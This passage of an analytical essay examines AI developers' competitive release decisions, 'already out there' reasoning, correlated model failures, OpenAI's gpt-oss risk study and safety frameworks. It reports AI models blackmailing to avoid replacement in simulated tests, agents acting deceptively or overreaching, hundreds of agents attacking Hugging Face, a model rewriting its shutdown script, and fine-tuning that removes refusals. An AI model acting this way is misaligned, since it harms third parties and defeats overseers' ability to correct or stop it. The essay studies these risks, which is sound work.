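Players in the urn experiments have no competitive reason to copy each other, because other players' guesses don't affect their earnings. In the race experiment, players can't learn anything about the danger from other players' moves. A real developer may follow a rival both to keep up and because it learns something about the danger from the rival's release, and outsiders can't always tell which reason led to its own release.

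New evidence of danger can help separate them. The developer from the earlier examples gains 2 from a safe release and loses 3 from a dangerous one, so it needs a 60% chance of safety to release. If it also loses *c* by holding back, because its customers leave for a rival, it should release whenever 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > −*c*, or *p* > (3 − *c*)/5, where *p* is the chance of safety.

Suppose this developer starts with the 5 to 2 odds of safety found in an urn cascade, and each unfavourable public test result halves those odds.

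| Cost of holding back | Chance of safety needed to release | Unfavourable public results needed to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1 |
| 1 | 40% | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 4 |
| 3 | 0% | No number is enough |

A developer that was only copying its rivals' judgment stops after one bad result. Under moderate pressure, it stops after two or four. If falling behind would be as bad as releasing a dangerous model, it continues regardless of the evidence, even though it judges the odds correctly.

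In this test, a developer that carries on after bad news may be relying on "already out there" reasoning rather than fearing its rivals. One that stops may have commercial reasons, since a public scandal can drive customers away from a whole type of product, so that holding back loses fewer sales. It therefore also helps to look at cases where competition changes but the safety evidence doesn't. If a rival signs up millions of new customers and nothing new emerges about the risks, a developer that was only learning from its rivals' judgment has no reason to hurry.

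Evidence of danger can stop a cascade only if it is public or much stronger than an ordinary private result. Actors in a cascade disregard their own unfavourable evidence, so Google's decision to go ahead against its reviewers' advice does not by itself show whether it was part of a cascade or had another reason, such as fear of falling behind.

The changes to Google's standards are more telling. A company that comes to believe chatbots are safer than it thought can keep its old standard, because more products will pass it. Competitive pressure lowers the standard, as in the second column of the table. Google's managers discussed accepting a lower score for fairness, curbing some harms instead of preventing them, and recalibrating the risk they would take. Pichai's remark that Google had perhaps looked too much at what goes wrong suggests that its estimates of the risk may also have changed,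 but the documents from that winter are mostly about how much risk to accept.

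## When a second dangerous model adds risk and when it does not

A developer can accept that its model is dangerous and still argue that releasing it would do no harm, because a rival has already released a similar one. In its strongest form, this "already out there" reasoning has five premises:

1. The first mover's model can do everything the follower's can, and it will stay available.
2. The first mover's safeguards are no stronger than the follower's.
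3. Without the follower's model, people would come to just as much harm through the first mover's.
4. The follower's model brings some benefit that the first mover's does not.
5. A developer should judge a release by the difference it makes.

If the premises hold, the follower should release its model, however dangerous the two models are. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Checking a rival's safeguards is hard in practice, and even a follower that could check them perfectly would have to show that its own release adds no harm, which may or may not be possible depending on the kind of harm.

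The added risk also depends on how strictly the follower interprets "similar". If each follower points to the previous release and its own model is 10% more dangerous, the tenth follower's model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the first mover's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI, instead of with a world without AI, can encourage "a gradual normalization of intolerable risks".

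### Misuse: who can reach which model

Suppose a terrorist wants a model's help with a biological weapon, and one capable model with weak safeguards is already available. According to Williams and colleagues, a second such model adds no risk only if three conditions hold: bad actors know about the first model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but they doubt that bad actors always know which models could help them, and they think a second model would probably give bad actors some extra help.

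Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a dangerous model if they had one, and 600 of them know about the first mover's model and can get it to work. The follower's model would reach 700 of the 1,000, including 500 who could already use the first mover's. The other 200 would gain access for the first time, raising the total with access by a third, from 600 to 800. The follower could still truthfully say that most of the people who might misuse its model already had an alternative.

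Those 200 might never have heard of the first mover, or might not know what its model can do. Some might lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model but could easily use a website. A well-known company's model could reach many such people even if it is less capable than an obscure rival's. A well-funded group is likely to know about every model and be able to run any of them, so the "already out there" argument is more convincing about governments than about amateurs.

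Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested the condition about using two models together. They paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weaker ones that often complied. In the most striking case, the pair succeeded at a harmful coding task 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. With a strong model's help, one weaker model's success rate rose from 24% to 50%, but another's rose only from 25% to 31%. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI model graded the results. But the strong model never had to answer a request its safeguards would block, so a follower with good safeguards can still add to the risk.

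In the example, suppose 2% of people with one model succeed in doing serious harm, and 4% of those with both. Before the second release, 600 people have a model and 12 succeed. Afterwards, 300 people have one model and 500 have both, so 26 succeed (6 plus 20). The number of people with access has grown by a third, but the number who succeed has more than doubled.

The second model also makes withdrawing the first less useful. If the first mover had the only such model and took it down after an attack, all 600 people would lose access. With the follower's model also on the market, only 100 of the 800 would. The first mover would have less reason to withdraw its model, and could say that the model makes no difference because the follower's is already out there.

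### Accidents: harm that grows with use

Accidents are harms that nobody intends, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or worsening a user's delusions. Williams and colleagues point out that these harms probably grow with the number of users. A person who takes bad advice from the follower's chatbot might otherwise have asked the first mover's chatbot or a doctor.

The added harm therefore depends on where the follower's users come from. Suppose the first mover's chatbot has 100 million users and causes one serious injury a year per 100,000 users, or 1,000 a year in total. The follower attracts 50 million users, of whom 40 million switch from the first mover and 10 million are new to chatbots.

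| Follower's chatbot | Injuries from the first mover's chatbot | Injuries from the follower's chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not released | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Released, equally dangerous | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Released, half as dangerous | 600 | 250 | 850 |

A second chatbot that is as dangerous as the first causes 500 injuries but adds only 100 to the total, because the other 400 would have happened with the first chatbot. One that is half as dangerous reduces the total by 150, because it draws people away from a worse product. In general, a second release reduces injuries if the ratio of its injury rate per user to the first product's is lower than the share of its users who would otherwise have used the first product. That share is 80% here, so the second chatbot has to be more than 20% safer per user.

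This is the best argument for a careful company to follow a careless one. It holds only while the follower stays more careful, so a company that weakens its safeguards to match the first mover's can no longer use it.

### Loss of control: whether models fail together

The worst accidents would involve an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes and can't be stopped by them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and note that a second one could double the risk. If the models fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* models fails is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1.99% for two models and 5.85% for six. If the models can fail only from a shared cause that makes all of them fail, the chance stays at 1% however many there are.

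Most cases probably lie between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models with failure probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ both fail:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if two equally risky models always fail together. For two models with a 1% risk each, it gives these results:

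| Correlation | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 0.26 | 0.27% | 1.73% |
| 0.36 | 0.37% | 1.63% |
| 0.9 | 0.90% | 1.10% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

The middle values come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements. Under one method of reading the models' internal activity, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If losses of control were correlated to the same degree, a second model would still add most of its own risk to the total. But these errors were ordinary factual mistakes, and rare disasters may be more or less correlated.

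The last column is the right measure only if one failure already does the most harm possible. If two failures would do twice the harm of one, correlation doesn't change the average harm, and the second model adds its full 1%. If escaped systems could help each other, as Williams and colleagues fear, a shared cause increases the harm, because both models would fail together 1% of the time instead of 0.01%.

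Models that share a flaw may still fail at different times. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common training method makes every model willing to break out of its developer's control, and each flawed model then has a separate 10% chance of getting an opportunity. The risk that at least one model breaks out is 1% with one model, 1.9% with two and 4.7% with six, not much less than if their flaws were independent. A follower therefore can't show that its release adds no risk just by pointing out that everyone trains models the same way.

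### What is known about shared failures

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) argues that the number of companies or model families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together, and that a group of near-identical agents "can fail as one".

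Other evidence is more directly about loss of control. In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in simulated companies where harmful conduct was the only way to reach a goal or avoid replacement. Models from every developer sometimes acted harmfully, which suggests a common cause. But in one version of the test, blackmail rates ranged from about 0% for one Meta model to 96% for one Anthropic model and one Google model.

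METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have done so. This also suggests a shared tendency. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives little information about how far the companies differed, because METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them.

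METR's investigation found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days in July 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). This shows that copies of one developer's model can fail together. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into real systems too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that in both companies' incidents, the models seemed intent on finishing their assigned tests rather than pursuing goals of their own.

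All four incidents that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Despite this shared cause, the models did not all behave the same way. One stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same episode, it usually continued the attack, so even identical models in the same situation do not always fail together. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

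This evidence fits the example of a shared flaw and separate opportunities better than it fits either extreme. A second developer's model probably adds much more than zero risk of loss of control, but less than its full risk.

### Benefits that are already out there

A follower may answer that its model also does good. Defenders can use such models. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used its own AI models to detect the intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

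But if attackers could already use the first mover's model, so could many defenders. A follower that counts only the harm its model adds should also count only the benefits it adds. Otherwise, it is measuring harm and benefit against different baselines. Added benefits might include a lower price, access for defenders whom the first mover turned away, or a fallback when the first mover's service is down. Some of these would also help attackers.

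A second model could also catch the first one's mistakes, though the measured gain is modest. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method of reading the models, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Tieman and Markou did better by choosing groups of five models that build their answers in different ways. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

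So the follower's premises are in tension. If its model is nearly identical to the first mover's, an attacker gains little from combining them, but the world also gains little from having both, and the release may mainly move revenue from one company to another. If the models differ enough to complement each other, attackers may also benefit from using them together.

### Does it matter who does the harm?

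Some people think a developer should not cause a harm even if it would happen anyway. Philosophers discussed the excuse that "someone else would do it" long before AI companies used it. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical or biological weapons because somebody else would take it otherwise.

Glover takes the excuse seriously, but points out that a refusal can have effects beyond the immediate result. He writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private for a similar reason.

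Glover also describes a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice the loss caused by any one bandit, yet all the villagers go hungry. Similarly, ten followers that each add a small risk can together add a large one.

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers a harder case, where a single contribution makes no difference. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. The death is overdetermined, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. Each killer can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act that makes nobody worse off can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

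A released model can go on doing harm for years. Next year's victims are still unharmed, and once both models are available, either would be enough to harm them. A follower might object that its release is more like shooting someone who is already dead, but that would be fair if the first model had done all its damage on the day it was released.

Jackson (1997), in *Which Effects?*, rejected Parfit's conclusion, arguing that the two killers act wrongly as a pair although neither act is wrong on its own. On that view, a follower whose release changes nothing does no wrong individually, but the developers still have good reason to agree on restraint.

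In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that acts of this kind usually have a small chance of making a large difference, and that this chance is enough to make them wrong. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the follower's release leads to an attack that would not have happened otherwise, and the attack would kill 10,000 people, the release causes ten deaths on average. Nefsky (2011) replied that in some cases no single act could ever make the difference. Kagan's argument seems to fit AI releases fairly well, because an attack either happens or doesn't, and a follower can seldom be certain that the attacker would have managed without its model.

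If a follower could be certain that its release would add no harm, anyone who judges acts only by their results would have to accept the excuse. Glover contrasts this with a principle he takes from the novelist Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to take part in a lie even if it will prevail anyway. A developer could withhold its model on that principle, but in this case its refusal would not protect anyone.

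Courts have faced a similar problem because they often ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can say that he would have fallen ill even if he had never worked at its mine. If a court accepted this argument from all five, the worker would get nothing, because so many companies had been careless. Courts in some jurisdictions therefore drop the but-for test in such cases and hold each company liable.

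Williams and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to AI companies when several models contribute to one person's injury, for instance by generating intimate images without consent. A company that introduces a safeguard and later weakens it because of a rival would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the risk. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, and the asbestos comparison fits less well when an attacker used only one model.

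### "It will exist soon anyway"

Developers also argue that a capability will soon exist whatever they do, even when no model with it is available yet. This prediction can be wrong. Even when it is right, releasing early adds harm in the meantime and leaves defenders less time to prepare. Other groups copied GPT-2, for example, but nobody published a full-size version for about six months.

The prediction can also make itself true. Suppose three developers could each release a dangerous model, and each would gain 2 from doing so. A developer that cares about the public would count a harm of 5 if it were the only one to release, leaving it 3 worse off. If somebody else releases anyway, its own model adds a harm of only 1, leaving it 1 better off. Let *q* be the probability it gives to somebody else releasing. It should release if

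*q* − 3(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > 75%.

If each developer puts *q* at 60%, all three hold back. If a false rumour of a coming release then raises *q* to 80%, all three release, for a total gain of 6 and a total harm of 7. Afterwards, each can correctly say that the capability would have existed without its own release, because the other two released as well. The outcome seems to confirm the rumour, although nobody had planned to release before hearing it.

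A developer can guard against this by asking which rivals would release even if they expected everyone else to hold back. If any would, the prediction is sound and restraint can only delay the release. Rivals that would release only because they expect others to are weak evidence that the capability is inevitable, much as copied guesses in the urn game are weak evidence about the urn.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, described its recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. That may well be true, but if every company waits for the rest of the field, none will apply them. Promises help only if rivals believe them, and a company has a motive to promise restraint and then release. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of the 2026 incidents that it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing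 frontier AI development". In the example, even imperfect verification would be enough if it lowered each developer's estimate from 80% to 70%, because all three would then hold back.

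## OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025: measuring what a release adds

A developer that thinks its model would add little risk can check this before release by comparing it with models that people can already download. OpenAI did so in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its researchers modified the larger model as an attacker might, measured how capable it became in dangerous areas, and published a comparison with rivals' models.

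### From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss

Open-weight models were not new by 2025. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them and soon anyone could download them. OpenAI kept its best models on its servers. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI wrote that this had let it disrupt hackers who were using models such as GPT-4. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

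In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. Its ability "surprised the world", Webster recalls in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On January 31, Sam Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy was not its highest priority. Asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, he called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years.

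Two months later, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model. *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (Tom's Guide) quotes his promise to evaluate it like any other model and to do "extra work" because people would modify it after release. VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI released two models on August 5, after missing a planned July date.

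### Why OpenAI followed

OpenAI's executives gave different reasons at different times. In the spring, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said that startups and developers wanted models they could adapt and run on their own machines (Willison, 2025). Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek looked like the direct cause, but that customer demand and OpenAI's shrinking lead probably mattered too.

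In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), a companion piece to its release post, OpenAI argued that the country whose models are most widely adopted shapes global standards. It also hoped that open models would give governments a reason to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI", which most readers would have taken as a reference to China. The piece named no rival model, and the release post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), did not mention DeepSeek.

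Two weeks later, Altman was blunter. He told CNBC that without a release from OpenAI, the world was heading towards being "mostly built on Chinese open source models", as quoted by Newsio (2025). He said this was not the only factor in the decision but that it "loomed large". NDTV names two of these models, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Kimi K2 came out months after OpenAI had announced its plan, so it can't have prompted the decision, though it may have strengthened it.

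Altman had some reason to emphasise China, because the White House had just endorsed open-weight models as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI. Still, a chief executive's admission that rivals influenced him is better evidence than launch material that doesn't mention them.

In these statements, OpenAI described DeepSeek's decision to release R1 as a source of competitive pressure, not as a sign that open weights were safe. In its safety documents, OpenAI used rivals' models as the baseline for measuring what gpt-oss would add. The releases that pushed OpenAI to publish therefore also made publishing look less risky. Whenever a rival publishes a capable model, other followers should likewise expect a greater competitive disadvantage from holding back and a lower measured risk from following.

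### Six steps for measuring added risk

The best-known method for judging what open-weight models add comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse a model, with what resources and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
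3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models raise the risk above that level.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose criminals send a company 1,000 fraudulent emails a day and its filter stops 99% of them, so 10 get through. An open-weight model then lets the criminals send 2,000 a day, and 20 get through. If the company improves its filter to stop 99.5%, the number falls back to 10. An analyst who looked only at what the model can write would report 1,000 extra emails a day. An analyst who followed all six steps would report that 10 extra emails a day got through at first, and none after the filter improved.

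The risk that a release adds can differ greatly between kinds of misuse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found a considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because someone with no expertise could use a model adapted to depict a particular person, and good defences were hard to find. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They point out that these six studies alone can't show that open weights increased the risk, though this doesn't make the studies wrong.

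The finding about software vulnerabilities soon became unreliable. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview was finding serious flaws in widely used software, and open-weight models were only months behind.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the method for deliberate misuse, so it leaves out accidents and loss of control. It also can't reveal harms that nobody has thought of, and it gives no way to weigh added risk against added benefit.

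### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's study concentrated on the fourth step. Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, although anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b further, a process known as malicious fine-tuning, to remove its refusals and make it as capable as possible, with one version for biology and one for cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level in that area.

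They compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models: an updated DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High". OpenAI's safety framework defines this level for each area of risk. In biology, a model rated High could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

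| gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3 | One point ahead on one internal test and behind on three; about level on outside tests | Behind in hacking contests; neither could complete the simulated network attacks without hints |
| Compared with open-weight rivals | Level or slightly ahead on three internal tests and clearly ahead on one; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on outside tests | No comparison |

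Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available in downloadable models, but would not advance it substantially. They write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that its internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the modified model was below High in both areas. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang also examined the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of the outside reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

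### What the comparison establishes

OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss was not dangerous enough to count as High and, separately, that it was not much better than what people already had. If the first claim is right, OpenAI's framework did not require the second, so OpenAI did not rest its case on "already out there" reasoning alone. For cybersecurity, it relied on the model's weak performance and made no comparison with open-weight rivals.

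In the biology comparison, Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training and a web browser, but they did no malicious fine-tuning on the other open-weight models. The comparison therefore underestimates what an attacker could get out of those models and exaggerates how far gpt-oss was ahead, so correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's case.

Other weaknesses in the study could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with better data or software might have made it more capable. They also compared models only by test scores, although models differ in how easily people can run and modify them. OpenAI advertised that gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and that the smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs several such processors. Some people who could not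 run R1 could therefore run gpt-oss, and they did not already have an equally good model available.

Comparing models one test at a time can also hide an advance. OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model came close to gpt-oss, but none was consistently the best. Suppose an attack requires three tasks, and a new model succeeds at each of them 60% of the time. Three existing models each succeed 60% of the time at a different one of the tasks and 40% at the other two. On every task, an existing model matches the new one. But an attacker who uses only one existing model completes the attack in about 10% of attempts (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 22% with the new model (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). To reach 22% with the existing models, an attacker would have to know which one to use for each task.

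A gap of a few points isn't necessarily small, either. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the chance of success at each step from 60% to 65% more than doubles the chance of completing it, from 0.6% to 1.3%. If the main obstacle is something a model can't help with, the same gap may make no difference. The tests measured capability, and estimating risk would also have required the steps on existing threats and defences that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

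On balance, the evidence supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was a modest step beyond the open-weight models of August 2025. It is much less useful for judging whether the level those models had reached was acceptable.

### The baseline moved during the test

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with the updated DeepSeek-R1. It added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the assessment. It concluded that these two models had advanced so far that gpt-oss would not significantly improve on the state of the art in biology.

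These releases made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance without changing what it could do. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, it would have had to defend a model several points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on the outside tests. It might still have called the gap insignificant, but with a weaker case.

After August, gpt-oss was part of the baseline for other developers' releases. Suppose the best model available at the start scores 50 on some measure of dangerous capability, and experts agree that a model scoring above 60 is too dangerous to release. Ten developers then release models in turn, each scoring 3% higher than the last.

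| Release | Score | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.5 | 3% | 3% |
| Fourth | 56.3 | 3% | 13% |
| Seventh | 61.5 | 3% | 23% |
| Tenth | 67.2 | 3% | 34% |

The seventh developer crosses the limit with a model barely more capable than the sixth developer's. It may be unable to detect the difference, because an increase of 3% is less than two points here, and Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests had margins of error several points wide.

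Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to High or beyond without any single release standing out. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### Measuring from a fixed date

Developers could instead measure every release from the same starting point, such as the best open-weight model of January 2025. If they agreed not to release models more than 10% above that level, the first three models in the example would pass, because the third is only 9% above it, but the fourth would not.

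A fixed baseline is a poor guide once another developer has ignored the limit. If a rival has already published a model 20% above the baseline, holding back a similar model 15% above it may prevent very little harm. Measured against the fixed baseline, though, releasing the second model would still count as adding the full 15%. The baseline also becomes outdated as defences improve, since an ability to exploit old software flaws matters less once people have repaired them. The choice of date is also partly arbitrary, and a 2022 baseline would make all ten models look much more dangerous than a 2025 baseline would.

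The moving baseline is better for estimating what one more release would change. The fixed baseline shows how much capability all the releases have added together, which a developer needs to know when considering an agreement with its rivals or asking a government to set a limit. Reporting both would take little extra work, because a developer can run the same tests on its own model, the latest rival model and an older one. Developers also need an absolute limit, like the 60 in the example or OpenAI's High level, because neither baseline shows how much capability is too much.

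Developers can also use closed models as a baseline, which rises as those models improve. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). With a gap of that size, an open-weight developer can almost always say that its model is less capable than a closed one already on the market. It could keep making this argument however dangerous both models became, even though only the closed model can be withdrawn.

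### Open-weight releases in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, made a similar comparison when it released its Inkling models in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that, because the models were not among the most capable, the company mainly asked whether publishing their weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and did a fine-tuning study to find the worst case. It concluded that a material increase in risk was unlikely.

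But Thinking Machines Lab called such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether people could use harmful abilities more easily because Inkling was accessible, simple to customise and able to handle images and sound as well as text. Wallace and colleagues left out these differences, among others, when they relied on test scores.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that makes comparison with other models part of its release process. It places each new model in one of three tiers for every area of risk, as Liu explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026):

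- A model below the strongest open-weight model can go out after passing the applicable safety evaluations.
- A model that equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model, but not the closed frontier, needs further analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- DeepSeek will publish the weights of a model at or above the closed frontier only if the remaining risk is well short of its red lines.

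When DeepSeek plans to release a model openly, it tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. Shortly before the policy appeared, the outside evaluator Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

If every developer published only models in the lowest tier, the gradual climb in the ten-release example wouldn't happen, because a model that must be weaker than the current best can't raise the maximum. But DeepSeek's threshold for that tier rises whenever another developer publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek could finish a model at the closed frontier, wait until other open-weight models overtook it, and then publish the same weights under the lightest review. If the gap in cybersecurity stayed at four to seven months,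 the wait would be about half a year. The added risk would have fallen by then, but the model would be as dangerous as before unless defences had improved.

Developers that made such a comparison and then withheld their weights are harder to find. A company that does this has little reason to announce it, so the published cases probably overrepresent comparisons that supported release. DeepSeek's policy provides for withholding a model, but it was only days old in early December.

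Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judges open-weight models mainly by what they can do. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the model the month before. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and some people had accused it of trying to protect its business.

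If Anthropic is right, GLM-5.3 is also a dangerous baseline for judging later releases. A developer with a slightly weaker model could truthfully say that releasing it would not add to the capabilities people can already download. DeepSeek's policy would place the weaker model in the lowest tier for cyberattacks, and only the ordinary safety evaluation could still prevent its release.

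## Safety frameworks that let a company respond to a competitor's weaker safeguards

DeepSeek's policy compares models' capabilities. Several of its Western rivals also compare companies' safeguards, and their safety frameworks leave room for weaker safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) measured risk against competitors' models, in some cases only by implication.

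If a competitor has weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous model, while Meta may conclude that the model isn't dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's, but since February 2026 it has promised less unconditionally, and it promises more only if its competitors are careful or far behind.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development.

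Section 4.3 makes an exception. It applies when another frontier developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
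- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Under the first condition, OpenAI can't lower its safeguards if it can't find out how well a rival protects its model. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and nobody outside the company has to agree. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

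The trigger is also broad, because it includes a model that a rival has developed but not released. Criminals can't use such a model unless somebody steals it, so it gives OpenAI little reason to weaken its own protections against misuse.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Before updating its framework, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium risk". It is hard to see how the exception would work for a critical-risk model, because OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards such a model needs, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

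A rival's model can also influence OpenAI less visibly. When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' released models already pose, using public evidence about their safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this step, so the group could accept modest safeguards partly because a rival's are weak, without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so the comparison might still become public.

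### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

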